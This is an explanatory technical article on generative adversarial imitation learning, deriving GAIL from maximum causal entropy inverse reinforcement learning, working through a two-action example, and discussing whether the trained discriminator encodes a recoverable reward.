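# The reward implied by adversarial imitation learning, and why it is ambiguous

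## Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, searching for behaviour that collects as much of a given reward as possible. Imitation learning, which can use both, trains a machine from demonstrations of a task, usually because the task is easier to show than to specify. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) copies an expert's behaviour without writing down a reward, but Ho and Ermon derived it from IRL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016).

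### States, actions and occupancy

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, a distribution p₀ over starting states, a transition rule P(s'|s,a) for the probability of each next state, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function r(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is

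r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. In much of the literature, including Ho and Ermon, the agent minimises a cost instead. A cost is −r, so the formulas here have their signs changed to use rewards.

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair:

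ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

These numbers add up to 1/(1−γ). Some authors, among them Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, multiply them by 1−γ so that they form a probability distribution. The occupancy measure is useful because of one identity:

expected return of π = Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a)

One can compute a policy's return by multiplying the number of visits to each state-action pair by that pair's reward and adding up the results, rather than summing rewards along each trajectory. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under every reward function, so an imitator that matches the expert's occupancy measure does not need the expert's reward function.

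Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The visits have to balance at every state s:

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') ρ(s',a')

The left side is the total visits to s. The right side counts the starts at s plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Every occupancy measure satisfies these flow equations, and any non-negative ρ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of the policy π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_{a'} ρ(s,a'), and of no other policy. Ho and Ermon take this result from earlier work by Syed and colleagues. At a state the policy never reaches, the ratio is zero over zero, so ρ determines the policy only at the states it visits. The result is useful because it turns a search over policies into a search over a convex region with linear boundaries, where the expected return is also linear.

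The smallest example has one state that always leads back to itself and two actions, left and right. With γ = 0.9, the flow equation is total = 1 + 0.9 × total, so the total occupancy is 10. A policy that goes left 73% of the time has occupancies of 7.3 for left and 2.7 for right. If the reward is 1 for left and 0 for right, the policy's expected return is 7.3.

### Soft-optimal behaviour

An optimal policy in that example would go left every time. People are less consistent, and a model that gives mistakes zero probability cannot explain data that contain one. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's goal includes a bonus for randomness so that the model can treat poor actions as random mistakes. The bonus is the entropy of the action choice, H = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is 0 when the choice is certain and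 log 2, about 0.69, for an even choice between two actions. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of rewards and bonuses follows a soft-optimal policy.

Let V(s) be the most that the agent can expect from state s onward, bonuses included, and let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a first:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

In state s the agent then picks probabilities that maximise Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) + H. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one, gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) + a constant. Normalising and substituting back gives

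V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

This is the softmax rule. Actions with higher Q are exponentially more likely, and no action has probability zero. V is a smoothed maximum that, as Kang notes, lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus the logarithm of the number of actions.

The advantage of an action is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). In ordinary reinforcement learning, it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. In the soft version, it equals log π(a|s), so it is never positive. Even the best action has a Q-value slightly below V(s), because V(s) also includes the entropy bonus for the current choice.

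The equations for the two-action loop can be solved by hand. Q(left) = 1 + 0.9V and Q(right) = 0.9V, so V = 0.9V + log(e + 1) = 0.9V + 1.313, which gives V = 13.13, Q(left) = 12.82 and Q(right) = 11.82. The advantages are −0.313 and −1.313, so the probabilities are e^(−0.313) = 0.73 for left and 0.27 for right. As a check, each visit contributes an average of 0.731 in reward and 0.582 in entropy bonus, and discounting makes the total worth ten such visits, or 13.13. Doubling the reward for left raises its probability to 0.88, so how reliably the agent appears to choose the better action depends on the size of the rewards relative to the bonus. Rewards of 6 and 5 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 1 and 0, which is the simplest case of several rewards fitting the same data.

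Economists who study sequences of choices derived the same softmax rule from different assumptions. Their agent always takes the best option, but the value of each option includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. Kang proves that the two models predict identical behaviour when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with unit scale. If a person's choices fit the softmax rule, an observer therefore cannot tell from them whether the person chooses randomly or responds to shocks the observer cannot see.

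### From behaviour back to reward

Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it appealed partly because it might yield computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, and it includes a reward of zero everywhere, whatever the policy. To choose among the candidates, they used a heuristic that favours a reward separating the observed policy as widely as possible from worse ones, which turned the search into a linear programme.

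Another line of work aimed to imitate the expert well without trying to find the true reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the kerb. Expected return is then the same weighted sum of the features' expected totals, so a learner that matches the expert's totals gets the same expected return, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to promise performance close to the expert's, while conceding that they might never recover the expert's reward. This is discouraging for anyone who wants the reward itself, because success at the task is no evidence that the weights are right.

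Many policies can match the same feature totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses among them by the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the least committed distribution that agrees with the data, and applies the method to drivers' routes. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the environment, and Gleave and Toyer show that maximising it creates a bias towards risky actions. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrects this by using causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent has seen by then. Maximising causal entropy while matching the expert's feature totals is a constrained optimisation problem with one multiplier per feature. The multipliers are reward weights,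 and the solution is the soft-optimal policy for those weights.

So the softmax rule has a second justification, which needs no theory of human error. Among all behaviours with the observed feature totals, it minimises the worst-case error (in log loss) of someone predicting the agent's next action. This guarantee applies to predictions and doesn't show that the weights are true. Ziebart and colleagues also tried causal entropy on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long. A rival method performed poorly because no flight that was optimal under any cost function could match the features of the noisy demonstrations. The optimal controller for the cost function learned with causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, though Ziebart and colleagues had given the method the correct (quadratic) form of the cost function.

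Ho and Ermon state maximum causal entropy IRL for rewards of any form. Writing π_E for the expert's policy, E_π[r] for the expected return of π and H(π) for its discounted causal entropy, the problem is

max over r, min over π, of: E_{π_E}[r] − E_π[r] − H(π)

The inverse problem can be read as a game in which one player picks a reward r that favors the expert over a rival policy, and the other picks the rival that does best under r, entropy bonus included. The expert's own policy is among the possible rivals, so the value can never exceed −H(π_E), and it reaches that ceiling exactly when the expert is soft-optimal for r. Solving the game means repeatedly raising the reward on state-action pairs that the expert visits more than the current rival does and lowering it on the others. In the two-action loop, with an expert who goes left 73% of the time and a first guess of zero reward for both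 actions, the rival splits its visits 5 to 5, while the expert's split is 7.3 to 2.7. The reward for left therefore goes up and the reward for right goes down, until left's reward is 1 higher than right's. Finding the rival is the computationally expensive step, because each new reward requires another round of reinforcement learning.

### Copying the actions instead

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the demonstrations by ordinary supervised learning, without using a reward. The states are the inputs and the expert's actions are the labels. The demonstrations cover only states that the expert reached, so one mistake puts the learner in a slightly unfamiliar state, where another mistake is more likely.

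Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on how a cloned policy's errors compound. If the policy errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states, and the penalty per step is at most 1, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra penalty would be about 0.1 per run if mistakes did not affect later steps, but compounding can raise it to 10. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions, and the learner is retrained on the enlarged dataset. The extra penalty then grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. DAgger requires an expert who remains available to label new states.

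How badly errors compound depends on conditions that the T² figure does not reflect. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss can need no more demonstrations for long tasks than for short ones, if total reward stays within a fixed range and the learner's class of policies includes the expert's and is not too complex. Experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game supported this result. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports strong dependence on task length in experiments where the learner could not represent the expert exactly, which suggests that this mismatch is a deeper cause than a shortage of data. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, as motor torques are, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task even if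 the system is smooth and stable. Robot engineers often have a policy commit to several actions at a time, and *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes part of the benefit to weaker compounding.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on physical control tasks, where the worry about behavioral cloning is most justified. They argue that IRL avoids the problem because it ranks whole trajectories instead of fitting single steps. But the learner then has to try out its policies in the environment or a simulator.

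### What a reward is for

Some people want the reward even when a clone works well. A reward can be more concise than a policy, since a few weights on features can replace a table of action probabilities for every state. It may also carry over to new settings. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot learning to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a certain junction but has no guidance at junctions the expert never used, whereas a robot that has learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through those junctions. Arora and Doshi argue similarly that small changes, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can spoil a learned policy while leaving the reward as valid as before. Both arguments rest on the assumption that the recovered reward is close to the expert's.

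Some researchers want to learn the reward itself. Kang mentions health economists who study physicians' treatment choices to learn how physicians weigh risk against benefit. The economists could not learn this from a policy that predicted every prescription correctly, or from a wrong reward that led to the same predictions.

Ho and Ermon, by contrast, wanted only to imitate the expert, and questioned the need to learn a reward first. Their method, GAIL, borrows from generative adversarial networks, which had recently succeeded at producing realistic images. Such a network consists of two models in competition. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator sees real and generated samples and estimates, for each sample x, the probability D(x) that it is real. Training pushes the discriminator to maximise the average of log D on real samples plus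 the average of log(1 − D) on generated ones, and pushes the generator towards samples that the discriminator classifies as real. Nobody has to define what makes a face realistic. If real samples have density p(x) and generated ones q(x), and the discriminator sees equal numbers of each, the best possible discriminator is D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is one half everywhere once the generator matches the data. GAIL replaces the generator with a policy and the pictures with state-action pairs.

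## How GAIL performs inverse reinforcement learning without writing down a reward

Ho and Ermon reached that replacement from IRL, though one could also defend it as a technique carried over from image generation. They asked which policy results from running IRL on an expert and then training an agent on the recovered reward. They found a description of this policy that doesn't include the reward, so an engineer can look for the policy directly.

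### A penalty on reward functions

They begin with the game from maximum causal entropy IRL. Its reward has a separate free number for every state-action pair, and so many free numbers easily overfit a limited set of demonstrations. Ho and Ermon therefore subtract a regulariser ψ(r), a penalty on the reward function as a whole:

IRL_ψ(π_E) = the r that maximises E_{π_E}[r] − ψ(r) − max over π of ( E_π[r] + H(π) )

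The regulariser has to be convex, which means that the penalty on the average of two reward functions never exceeds the average of their penalties. It may be infinite for some rewards, which rules them out. The next step trains a policy on the result, entropy bonus included:

RL(r) = the π that maximises E_π[r] + H(π)

Proposition 3.2 in Ho and Ermon's paper describes what the two steps produce together:

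RL(IRL_ψ(π_E)) = the π that minimises −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π)

Here ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. (Ho and Ermon use costs, so they write the difference as ρ_π − ρ_E.) The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ:

ψ*(x) = max over r of ( Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) r(s,a) − ψ(r) )

With x = ρ_E − ρ_π, the sum is the expert's return minus the policy's return under r. The conjugate is therefore the maximum, over all rewards, of this difference minus the penalty on the reward. For example, the penalty ψ(r) = ½ Σ r² has the conjugate ψ*(x) = ½ Σ x², because the best r is x itself. This formula replaces the search over rewards, so with this penalty one can skip IRL and train a policy to shrink the squared difference between its own visits and the expert's, while keeping its entropy high.

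### Why two steps collapse into one

The proof puts everything into one function of an occupancy measure ρ and a reward r:

L(ρ, r) = −H(ρ) − ψ(r) + Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ(s,a))

One player picks ρ to minimize L and the other picks r to maximize it. When the problem is written in occupancies instead of policies, the expected return is linear in ρ, and Ho and Ermon show that the entropy H(ρ) is strictly concave. For any fixed reward, L is therefore strictly convex in ρ and has a single minimum. For any fixed ρ, L is concave in r. The set of occupancy measures is convex, closed and bounded. Under these conditions, a minimax theorem guarantees that the minimum over ρ of the maximum over r equals the maximum over r of the minimum over ρ, so the order of play doesn't matter.

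IRL first minimises L over ρ for each reward, then picks the reward r̃ with the highest minimum. The formula in Proposition 3.2 reverses this order, since ψ* already contains the best reward for each ρ, and it yields some occupancy ρ_A. Because both orders reach the same value, ρ_A and r̃ form a saddle point. With r̃ fixed, no other occupancy makes L smaller, and with ρ_A fixed, no other reward makes it larger. Training an agent on r̃ also minimises L with r̃ fixed, because the remaining terms do not depend on ρ. This minimum is unique, so the agent's occupancy is ρ_A, and only one policy has that occupancy.

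The policy and the reward are thus the two coordinates of one saddle point. IRL computes the reward, and reinforcement learning then recovers the policy from it.

The two-action loop makes this concrete. Let p be the share of left turns and δ the amount by which left's reward exceeds right's, and leave out the penalty. With h(p) for the entropy of a single choice and an expert who goes left 73.1% of the time,

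L = 10 × ( −h(p) + δ (0.731 − p) )

For a fixed δ, L is lowest where log(p/(1−p)) = δ, which is the softmax rule. For a fixed p, L is a straight line in δ with slope 10 × (0.731 − p), so it is flat only at p = 0.731. The saddle point is therefore p = 0.731 and δ = 1, where L = −5.82, and we can solve for either p or δ first.

### Rewards as prices

When ψ is constant, IRL has no preference among rewards. If the policy visits any pair more or less often than the expert does, some reward makes the expert's lead as large as one likes, so ψ* is infinite. Only an exact match keeps it finite. Ho and Ermon prove this case separately, starting from the problem

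maximise H(ρ) subject to ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every s and a

The constraints in this problem leave only one candidate, so the useful part is the Lagrange multipliers. A multiplier replaces a constraint with a term that raises or lowers the objective in proportion to how far the constraint is broken. Here the multiplier for each state-action pair is r(s,a). With the right multipliers, an agent that maximises reward plus entropy visits every pair exactly as often as the expert does, even though the constraints are no longer imposed. Unregularised IRL recovers these multipliers as its rewards.

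The derivative of −H(ρ) with respect to ρ(s,a) is log π(a|s), so r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) is one valid set of multipliers, though others work equally well. In the loop, this reward is −0.313 for left and −1.313 for right, a difference of 1 as before. Older IRL methods alternate between adjusting the reward and retraining the rival policy. This is dual ascent, which is efficient only when the inner problem, here the retraining, is quick to solve.

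Exact matching is of little use with real data, though. In a large environment, the demonstrations miss most state-action pairs, so the estimated expert occupancy is zero for most pairs, and a policy that matched it exactly could never enter a state missing from the demonstrations. Exact matching would also impose one constraint for each state-action pair.

### Three regularisers

Ho and Ermon compare three choices of ψ, each of which gives a different measure of distance between the policy's visits and the expert's.

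| Regulariser | Rewards it allows | Distance ψ* | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All, with equal penalty | Infinite unless the occupancies are equal | Exact matching |
| Zero inside a linear class, infinite outside | Weighted sums of chosen features, with bounded weights | The expert's largest lead under any reward in the class | Apprenticeship learning |
| ψ_GA | All positive rewards, with a penalty that depends on the expert's visits | Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to constants | GAIL |

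The linear class covers the apprenticeship learning of Abbeel and Ng. If the vector of weights has length at most 1, the expert's largest lead is the ordinary distance between the two lists of feature totals. If instead the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, as in a method by Syed and Schapire, it is the expert's lead on the single feature where the policy trails most. Both are quick to compute, and Ho and Ermon had already used them with colleagues to train large neural-network policies. But the method has to express the expert's behaviour as a reward in the class, so it can miss behaviour that the features don't measure. For example, if the only features are speed and distance from the kerb, a policy that never signals before turning can match a careful driver's feature totals exactly.

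GAIL's regulariser allows far more rewards. In terms of rewards it reads

ψ_GA(r) = Σ_{s,a} ρ_E(s,a) ( r(s,a) − log(1 − e^{−r(s,a)}) ) if r is positive everywhere, and infinity otherwise

For each state-action pair the expert visits, the penalty is lowest at r = log 2. It rises to infinity as r approaches zero and grows roughly in proportion to r when r is large. The formula for ψ_GA includes the expert's visits, so ψ_GA changes with the data and cannot be read as a prior belief about which rewards are plausible.

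Ho and Ermon chose this odd-looking formula for its conjugate. Inserting it into the definition of ψ* cancels the term ρ_E r and leaves, for each pair, the maximum over r of ρ_E log(1 − e^{−r}) − ρ_π r. Now write D = 1 − e^{−r}, which lies between 0 and 1. Then −r = log(1 − D), and

ψ_GA*(ρ_E − ρ_π) = max over D of Σ_{s,a} ( ρ_E(s,a) log D(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)) )

This is the training objective of a discriminator that separates the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's. The change of variable r = −log(1 − D) replaces the reward with a classifier D. As with images, the best classifier is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). When the occupancies ρ_E and ρ_π each sum to 1, Kang gives the maximum of the objective as −log 4 plus twice their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their midpoint, averages the results, and is zero only when the two are equal. Any strictly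 decreasing convex classification loss, not only the logistic loss used here, leads to a regulariser and an imitation method in the same way.

The proposition does not guarantee exact imitation for every ψ. In the two-action loop, ψ_GA with the full entropy bonus produces a policy that goes left only 58% of the time, instead of the expert's 73%, because ψ_GA penalises the larger rewards needed to match the expert. The corresponding reward favours left by 0.32 instead of 1. Ho and Ermon address this by weighting the entropy bonus by λ. At λ = 0.01, the policy in the loop is within half a percentage point of the expert. Proposition 3.2 still applies for any λ above zero, with a rescaled regulariser, but at λ = 0, which they used in nearly all their experiments, it applies only as a limit.

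### The algorithm

GAIL represents the policy and the discriminator by neural networks and repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states and actions.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, to raise the average of log D on the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) on the policy's.
3. Give each recorded pair the reward −log(1 − D(s,a)), and estimate Q(s,a), the discounted sum of these rewards from that pair onward.
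4. Take one step on the policy that makes actions with high Q more likely, plus λ times a step towards higher entropy.

For the policy step, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update, because gradients estimated from samples are noisy. This step treats the reward as fixed, even though the discriminator D depends on the policy. The resulting gradient is correct when D is optimal, because a small change in D then has no first-order effect on the objective. After a single update, D is only approximately optimal, and the method relies on small steps to keep it close to the optimum.

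Suppose the policy being trained starts with 5 left turns and 5 right turns, while the expert makes 7.3 and 2.7. The best discriminator gives 7.3/12.3 = 0.59 for left and 2.7/7.7 = 0.35 for right. The rewards are 0.90 and 0.43, so the policy shifts towards left. As it shifts, the two rewards approach each other, and they are equal when its visits match the expert's and D is one half everywhere.

GAIL never solves a complete reinforcement learning problem for any one reward, so it doesn't need the inner loop of older IRL methods. As a result, the reward in step 3 fits the current policy, and the next round replaces it.

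### Testing the premises

The derivation assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that can be set freely for each state-action pair. GAIL is mainly meant for environments where neither assumption holds, so a network of limited size replaces the table of rewards. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that when none of the allowed rewards explains the expert, IRL returns the one under which the expert is least suboptimal. If an allowed reward does explain the expert and the entropy bonus is included, reinforcement learning on the reward IRL returns recovers the expert's occupancy exactly.

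In practice, convexity is the assumption that fails most clearly. L is convex in occupancies and concave in rewards, but neither has a simple relation to a neural network's weights. The proposition identifies a saddle point but does not guarantee that alternating gradient steps will reach it. Kang lists common problems with adversarial training: the updates may not converge, they may converge to a poor saddle point, or the learner may reproduce only some of the behaviours in the data.

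The expert's exact occupancy is also unknown and has to be estimated from demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate how many are enough when the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the features lie between −1 and 1, and the absolute weights add up to at most 1. With (32/ε²) log(2d/δ) demonstrations, the learner comes within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ, measured on a return that is scaled by 1 − γ and includes the entropy bonus. For ten features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 19,173 demonstrations, each 42 steps long when γ = 0.9. A thousand features would raise the number only to about 33,900. These are worst-case figures, and GAIL's experiments needed far fewer demonstrations, but the formula shows why limiting the reward class helps. Within these limits, the number of demonstrations grows only logarithmically with the number of features, while a reward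 with a free value for every state-action pair has no such guarantee.

The last premise is that IRL has an answer at all, and for a simple kind of expert it has none. Take an expert in the loop who always goes left. Without a penalty, the value of a reward that favours left by δ, once the rival has responded, is

−10 log(1 + e^{−δ})

This is −3.13 at δ = 1, −0.067 at δ = 5 and −0.0005 at δ = 10. It keeps rising towards zero without reaching it. For any finite reward, a larger one does better, because a soft-optimal agent gives every action some probability, and only an infinite difference in reward would stop it from ever turning right. The multiplier log π_E(a|s) also fails for the right turn, because the expert takes it with probability zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

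With an entropy bonus, no finite reward explains an expert who always picks the same action in a given state, because the slope of entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call penalties on the policy with this property steep. They avoid the problem by assuming that some reward explains the expert. A squared penalty isn't steep, so an observer who assumed one could explain a perfectly consistent expert with finite rewards. In an example from their earlier paper with two actions worth 0 and 2, an agent with the entropy bonus picks the better action 88% of the time, while an agent with a squared penalty always picks it.

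This gap matters in practice because optimal policies in ordinary reinforcement learning are often deterministic, and many actions never occur in any finite set of demonstrations. In such cases, copying the expert still solves the occupancy-matching problem, but the two-step procedure that motivated it has no solution. GAIL's penalty keeps the rewards in the loop finite but makes the imitation less accurate. With a full-strength entropy bonus, the learned policy goes left 71% of the time when the expert always does, and a smaller bonus brings it closer to the expert.

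### Equal visits earn equal returns

If training succeeds and the policy's occupancy equals the expert's, the two earn the same return under every reward, including the expert's true one. For example, a driver may take the ring road because it is fast or because it has few traffic lights. An imitator that drives the same roads equally often serves both motives as well as the driver does, and its training doesn't depend on which motive was real. As long as the environment stays the same, imitation can succeed completely without identifying the expert's reward.

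Nearly matching the expert's visits also limits how much return the imitator can lose. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that if every reward is between −1 and 1, the imitator's return falls short of the expert's by at most the total difference in visits (with occupancies scaled to add up to 1) divided by 1 − γ. A policy that goes left 70% of the time instead of the expert's 73.1% has a total difference of 0.062, so with γ = 0.9 it loses at most 0.62, whatever the reward is within that range.

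The guarantee requires matching the joint occupancy of states and actions. Some variants of GAIL compare only states, which is useful when the demonstrations do not record actions. Bergerault and colleagues construct a two-player, three-state game in which a learned pair of policies visits every state exactly as often as the expert pair. With γ = 0.9, the expert pair's return is 6.7 and the learned pair's is −10, because the rewards depend on actions that the comparison ignores.

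Even a perfect match of states and actions does not constrain what the imitator does in states that the expert never visits. For a single agent this is harmless, since the imitator never visits them either. With several players, one can deviate and lead the others into situations that no demonstration covered. Bergerault and colleagues adapt an earlier example to show that the resulting loss can be as large as rewards allow, up to a constant factor, even when the occupancies are identical. If every state has some chance of being visited, an exact match recovers the experts' equilibrium.

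Kang explains why matching occupancies does not help to recover the reward indirectly, by fitting a value function Q to the imitator and solving the equation that links Q to rewards. That equation has to hold at every state-action pair, but matching occupancies constrains only the visit-weighted average of its errors. Errors of opposite sign can cancel, so the recovered rewards can be wrong at every pair.

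### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure walk. Each task has a known reward, which they used only to train an expert with TRPO and to score the imitators. They recorded demonstrations from the expert, each about 50 state-action pairs long. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two apprenticeship learning methods with linear rewards, using the same policy network design for every method.

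On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%, GAIL scored at least 70% in almost every case. The gap between GAIL and cloning was widest on Humanoid, the hardest task, where the expert scored 9,575. With 80 demonstrations, GAIL scored 10,201 and cloning 1,397. With 240 demonstrations, cloning scored 5,661, just under 60% of the expert's score. The two linear methods scored between about 5,100 and 5,400 regardless of the number of demonstrations, as one would expect if the narrow class of rewards limited them. On Ant, a four-legged walker, both linear methods did worse than random actions.

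GAIL's advantage varied by task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, matching linear features already equalled the expert with four demonstrations, so richer rewards could hardly improve the result. In Ho and Ermon's averages, feature matching scored slightly higher than GAIL on mountain car for three of the four dataset sizes, although they write that GAIL always beat the other methods on the three classic tasks, including mountain car. GAIL did clearly worse than cloning on Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11 and GAIL −67, which is worse than the −43 of random actions. A small entropy bonus (λ = 0.001) improved GAIL's score to −32.

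GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. For Humanoid, it collected 50,000 state-action pairs in each of 1,500 rounds, or 75 million in total, to imitate as few as 4,000 pairs from the expert. Ho and Ermon found that it needed about as much interaction as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward. All the scores are returns under that true reward. A policy can get high returns just by matching how often the expert visits each state-action pair, so the scores are not evidence about the reward implied by the discriminator.

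### Adversarial imitation in 2025 and 2026

Many later methods build on GAIL. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) presents it as a way to address the drift into unfamiliar states that occurs in behavioral cloning, and describes extensions to different parts of the method. One extension adds a network trained to recover the hidden code behind each trajectory.

GAIL's main drawback is still its need to interact with the environment, and theoretical bounds also call for far more interactions than demonstrations. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) collects known bounds for several settings. In one result, for a finite environment with |S| states, |A| actions, episodes of H steps and a deterministic expert, the number of demonstrations required grows in proportion to H^{3/2}|S| and the number of interactions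 in proportion to H³|S|²|A|, ignoring logarithms and the desired accuracy. With 100 states, 4 actions and 100 steps, the expression for interactions is 400,000 times the one for demonstrations. These are upper bounds on what certain algorithms require, and practical methods may do much better.

Learning by trial and error is not always possible with robots or patients, so researchers have looked for versions of adversarial imitation learning that use only recorded data. Kang describes the results as mixed. Li and colleagues (2022) attributed one such method's gains over a strong behavioural cloning baseline to differences in network design and regularisation, rather than to its correction for off-policy data.

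Later experiments found little benefit from starting GAIL with a policy cloned from the expert, although Ho and Ermon had expected this to make learning much faster. The benefit was small because the clone's performance collapsed early in training. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute the collapse to the reward, which starts out random, so the first updates train a good policy on a random reward. In their bound on the gap between expert and imitator, cloning reduces the term for the initial policy but does not change the term for the initial reward.

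Xu and colleagues propose using the cloned policy π to initialise the reward as well as the policy, with log π(a|s) as the starting reward. This estimates log π_E(a|s), the multiplier from the constant-regulariser case. For a soft-optimal expert, log π_E(a|s) differs from the true reward only by a term that leaves the difference in return between any two policies unchanged, so Xu and colleagues can use the estimate without knowing the true reward. On eight simulated control tasks, with three random seeds each, the method learned at least as fast as earlier adversarial methods. On four of the tasks, it approached the expert's performance with far fewer interactions. Initialising only the policy from the clone was about as fast as no pretraining. The proof covers only finite environments and includes an error term that further training cannot reduce. Halving that term requires four times as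 many demonstrations.

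## What reward the discriminator holds when training ends

Xu and colleagues put a reward into adversarial training at the start, but researchers disagree about whether the discriminator holds one at the end. Ho and Ermon proved that the learned policy is the one that IRL followed by reinforcement learning would produce, which suggests that GAIL performs IRL implicitly. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that GAIL does not recover a reward. They argue that the best discriminator can only guess against a perfect imitator, so D is one half for every state and action, and any reward computed from D is the same everywhere. Kang likewise calls GAIL "not a reward-recovery algorithm", and the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* lists GAIL under adversarial imitation, which it separates from IRL.

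*Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that Ho and Ermon's original paper focused on the policy and did not analyse the learned reward. Both claims about the final reward are correct, but for different values of the entropy weight λ.

### What the entropy weight does

With D held at its saddle-point value, GAIL's policy maximises

E_π[ −log(1 − D) ] + λ H(π)

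Dividing by λ gives the usual problem with a full-strength entropy bonus. At the saddle point, the learned policy is therefore soft-optimal for the reward

r(s,a) = −log(1 − D(s,a)) / λ

For any λ above zero, a fully trained discriminator holds a reward that explains the learned policy once the reward is divided by λ. As λ shrinks, the policy settles near the expert's, so the rescaled reward differences that produce it approach fixed values. The differences in −log(1 − D) itself must then shrink in proportion to λ.

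At λ = 0, every state-action pair that the expert visits has the same reward, log 2 (about 0.693), so training an agent from scratch on this reward would not favor the expert's most common action over its rarest. Ho and Ermon used λ = 0 on every task except Reacher, so in most of their experiments, if training had succeeded perfectly, the discriminator would have contained no information about which of the expert's actions were better.

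### An expert who chooses 80/20

If the expert in the earlier one-state loop goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, and the policy goes left with probability p, the best discriminator gives a reward of log(1 + 0.8/p) for left and log(1 + 0.2/(1−p)) for right. The saddle point is the value of p at which the left reward minus the right reward, divided by λ, equals log(p/(1−p)). The figures below are calculated from these formulas, not measured in an experiment.

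| λ | Policy (left/right) | Reward for left | Reward for right | Gap divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61/39 | 0.842 | 0.411 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 76/24 | 0.720 | 0.605 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 79.6/20.4 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 1.36 |
| 0 | 80/20 | 0.693 | 0.693 | undefined |

As λ falls towards zero, the rescaled gap tends to ln(80/20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, the gap that makes an 80/20 expert soft-optimal. At λ = 0, the gap is zero, so it cannot be rescaled.

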